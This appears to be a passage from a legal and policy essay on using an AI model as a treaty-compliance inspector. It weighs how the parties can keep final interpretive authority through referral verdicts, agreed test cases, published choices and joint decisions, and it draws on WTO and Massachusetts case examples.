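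A more serious reply is to dispute the fourth premise. States regularly accept courts whose rulings they can't predict, and a state that signs a treaty providing for an inspector has accepted the inspector's interpretations in advance.

Gray gives a useful example in arguing against the theory that a ruler commands whatever the ruler allows. A man hires an architect, who puts the staircase where architects usually put staircases. The owner never thought about the staircase, so it is a stretch to call it his creation merely because he could have forbidden it. But he did hire the architect, so he can't object to the staircase just because he would have drawn it differently. Consent of this sort can justify an inspector's verdicts without making them the parties' own choices. It would be better to conclude that delegation lets someone else complete the agreement, with the parties' permission.

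The extent of that permission can surprise the state that gave it. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to open its market for "sound recording distribution services". Other members later argued that this covered music sent electronically. According to Venzke, China replied that "temporal variations in language" couldn't expand its obligations. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled against China, holding that the words were general enough for their coverage to change over time. China had consented to the WTO's system for settling disputes, whether or not its negotiators had foreseen this reading.

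A state could give better-informed consent to a model than to a court. Governments can't test a judge on ten thousand hypothetical cases before an appointment, but they can test a model this way and refuse to sign if they dislike the answers. They would still learn only about the cases they had thought to include. A court publishes reasons, which let a government see how its interpretation of the rules is changing, but a model that reports only whether a violation occurred would give neither state this warning.

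*Treaty-Following AI* defends its proposal on related grounds. It argues that the structure of international law stays much as it was, because the treaty is a stable, certified text that guides AI agents and the agents don't become legal actors with duties of their own. That is right about the agents' formal status. But the clergy Hoadly criticised didn't claim to be lawmakers either, and his complaint was about who had the final word.

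The best argument for a model is that it may drift less than a tribunal. Gray gives an example of drift from Massachusetts. In 1849 its highest court held that a stable-keeper who had hired out a horse on a Sunday, for a drive to Nahant, couldn't sue the customer for wrongfully driving it to Nantasket instead. In 1871 the same court decided that he could. A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a fixed archive would probably have given the same answer in both years. That would reassure a state worried that a tribunal will gradually turn against it.

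However, a completely fixed inspector can't follow the Vienna rules, which require interpreters to consider what the parties have agreed and done since they signed. Someone has to add records of those agreements and actions to the archive, and each addition may change the model's reading. The same wording can also produce new results as technology changes, as China's commitment did.

The parties will eventually have to replace the model, perhaps because someone finds a security flaw or because it can't assess newer systems. Suppose the old and new models classify 2% of 500 common types of project differently. Those ten types would change from lawful to unlawful, or the reverse, on the day of the switch, although nobody had amended the treaty. A tribunal's interpretations drift more slowly, and its published reasons give governments time to object. The parties could reduce the disruption by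 running both models on past cases and deciding each difference themselves before the switch, which would return that part of the interpreting to them.

### Ways to keep authority with the parties

The argument is strongest against an inspector that must answer every question and whose verdicts are final. Negotiators can change either feature, though each method has a drawback.

| Device | What the parties keep | What it costs |
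|---|---|---|
| A third verdict, "unclear, refer back" | The decision in cases the inspector recognises as unsettled | Delay, and a hint to the rival that a project is unusual |
| An annex of agreed test cases | The reading of each listed case | Months of negotiation, and a guide for anyone designing a project just outside the list |
| A rule that the treaty text prevails over the code | The right to challenge a verdict that follows the code but not the treaty | Less certainty, and a need for someone to judge the challenge |
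| Published interpretive choices | Knowledge of how the inspector reads each term | Help for evaders, and pressure to object promptly to every reading |
| Joint decisions that bind the inspector | The final word | Either state can block a decision |

The third verdict is the simplest device, but an inspector can refer only the cases it recognises as doubtful, as with Waismann's gold. The parties could require a referral whenever several models disagree, which would catch more cases but add to the delay. Suppose the inspector examines 200 projects a year and refers 10% of them, and the parties take six months to settle each referral. About ten disputes will be open at any time. If it refers 30%, about thirty will be open. A state that benefits from delay could raise the number by designing projects close to the limit of what the treaty allows.

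Test cases work better with agreed reasons attached. If an annex lists a repair tool as lawful without a reason, an inspector won't know whether the tool is lawful because of its customers or because it can't reach a live network. But negotiators find reasons the hardest part to agree on. Two states might both accept the repair tool but disagree about why, and asking them for a reason could undo their agreement on the case.

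Giving priority to the text protects a state from a programmer's error, but someone still has to judge a challenge when the text is unclear. If that is the human tribunal that *Treaty-Following AI* suggests, the parties have given the tribunal the final decision.

Publishing the inspector's choices helps only if readers notice what each choice changes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* compares two versions of a rule for chatbots. One requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the other requires it not to "promote or condone" torture. A neutral answer to a question about medieval prisons could break the first version but not the second. Yet most of the seven people who checked the researchers' revised rules saw no substantial change in meaning. When a judge model applied each version under twelve methods of interpretation, average disagreement,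 measured as entropy, was 0.265 for the first and 0.027 for the second. A drafting team that wanted clear rules would therefore prefer the second, and nobody might object to losing the duty to oppose torture. Each government would need its own lawyers to check for such differences, since the other side has no reason to point them out.

Joint decisions most directly address Hoadly's concern that the interpreter becomes the lawmaker, because the parties can overrule the inspector on a single point and leave the rest of its work in place. NAFTA's ministers did this with their interpretive note, and the Iran deal's Joint Commission did something similar when it decided which uranium to leave out of the stockpile count. A treaty can also require the inspector to apply each decision only from a set date, so that neither state faces accusations over conduct that was allowed at the time.

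With only two parties, however, each has a veto, so the rule that applies while they disagree may matter more than the procedure for agreeing. If a laboratory may continue using a disputed method, its government has little reason to settle. If the laboratory must stop, the rival government can delay an honest project for years by refusing to discuss the method. The treaty could instead let the inspector's reading apply until the parties replace it, which keeps inspections going. But if they never agree, the inspector will have permanently decided what the rule means.

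Negotiators could limit this by making a provisional reading expire after a year unless both states renew it. If it expired, the inspector would report cases on that point as unsettled until the states agreed on another reading, so they would know where their treaty had a gap. Negotiators could also set a different interim rule for each kind of activity, letting routine repairs continue but requiring a pause for irreversible work, such as releasing a self-copying attack tool.
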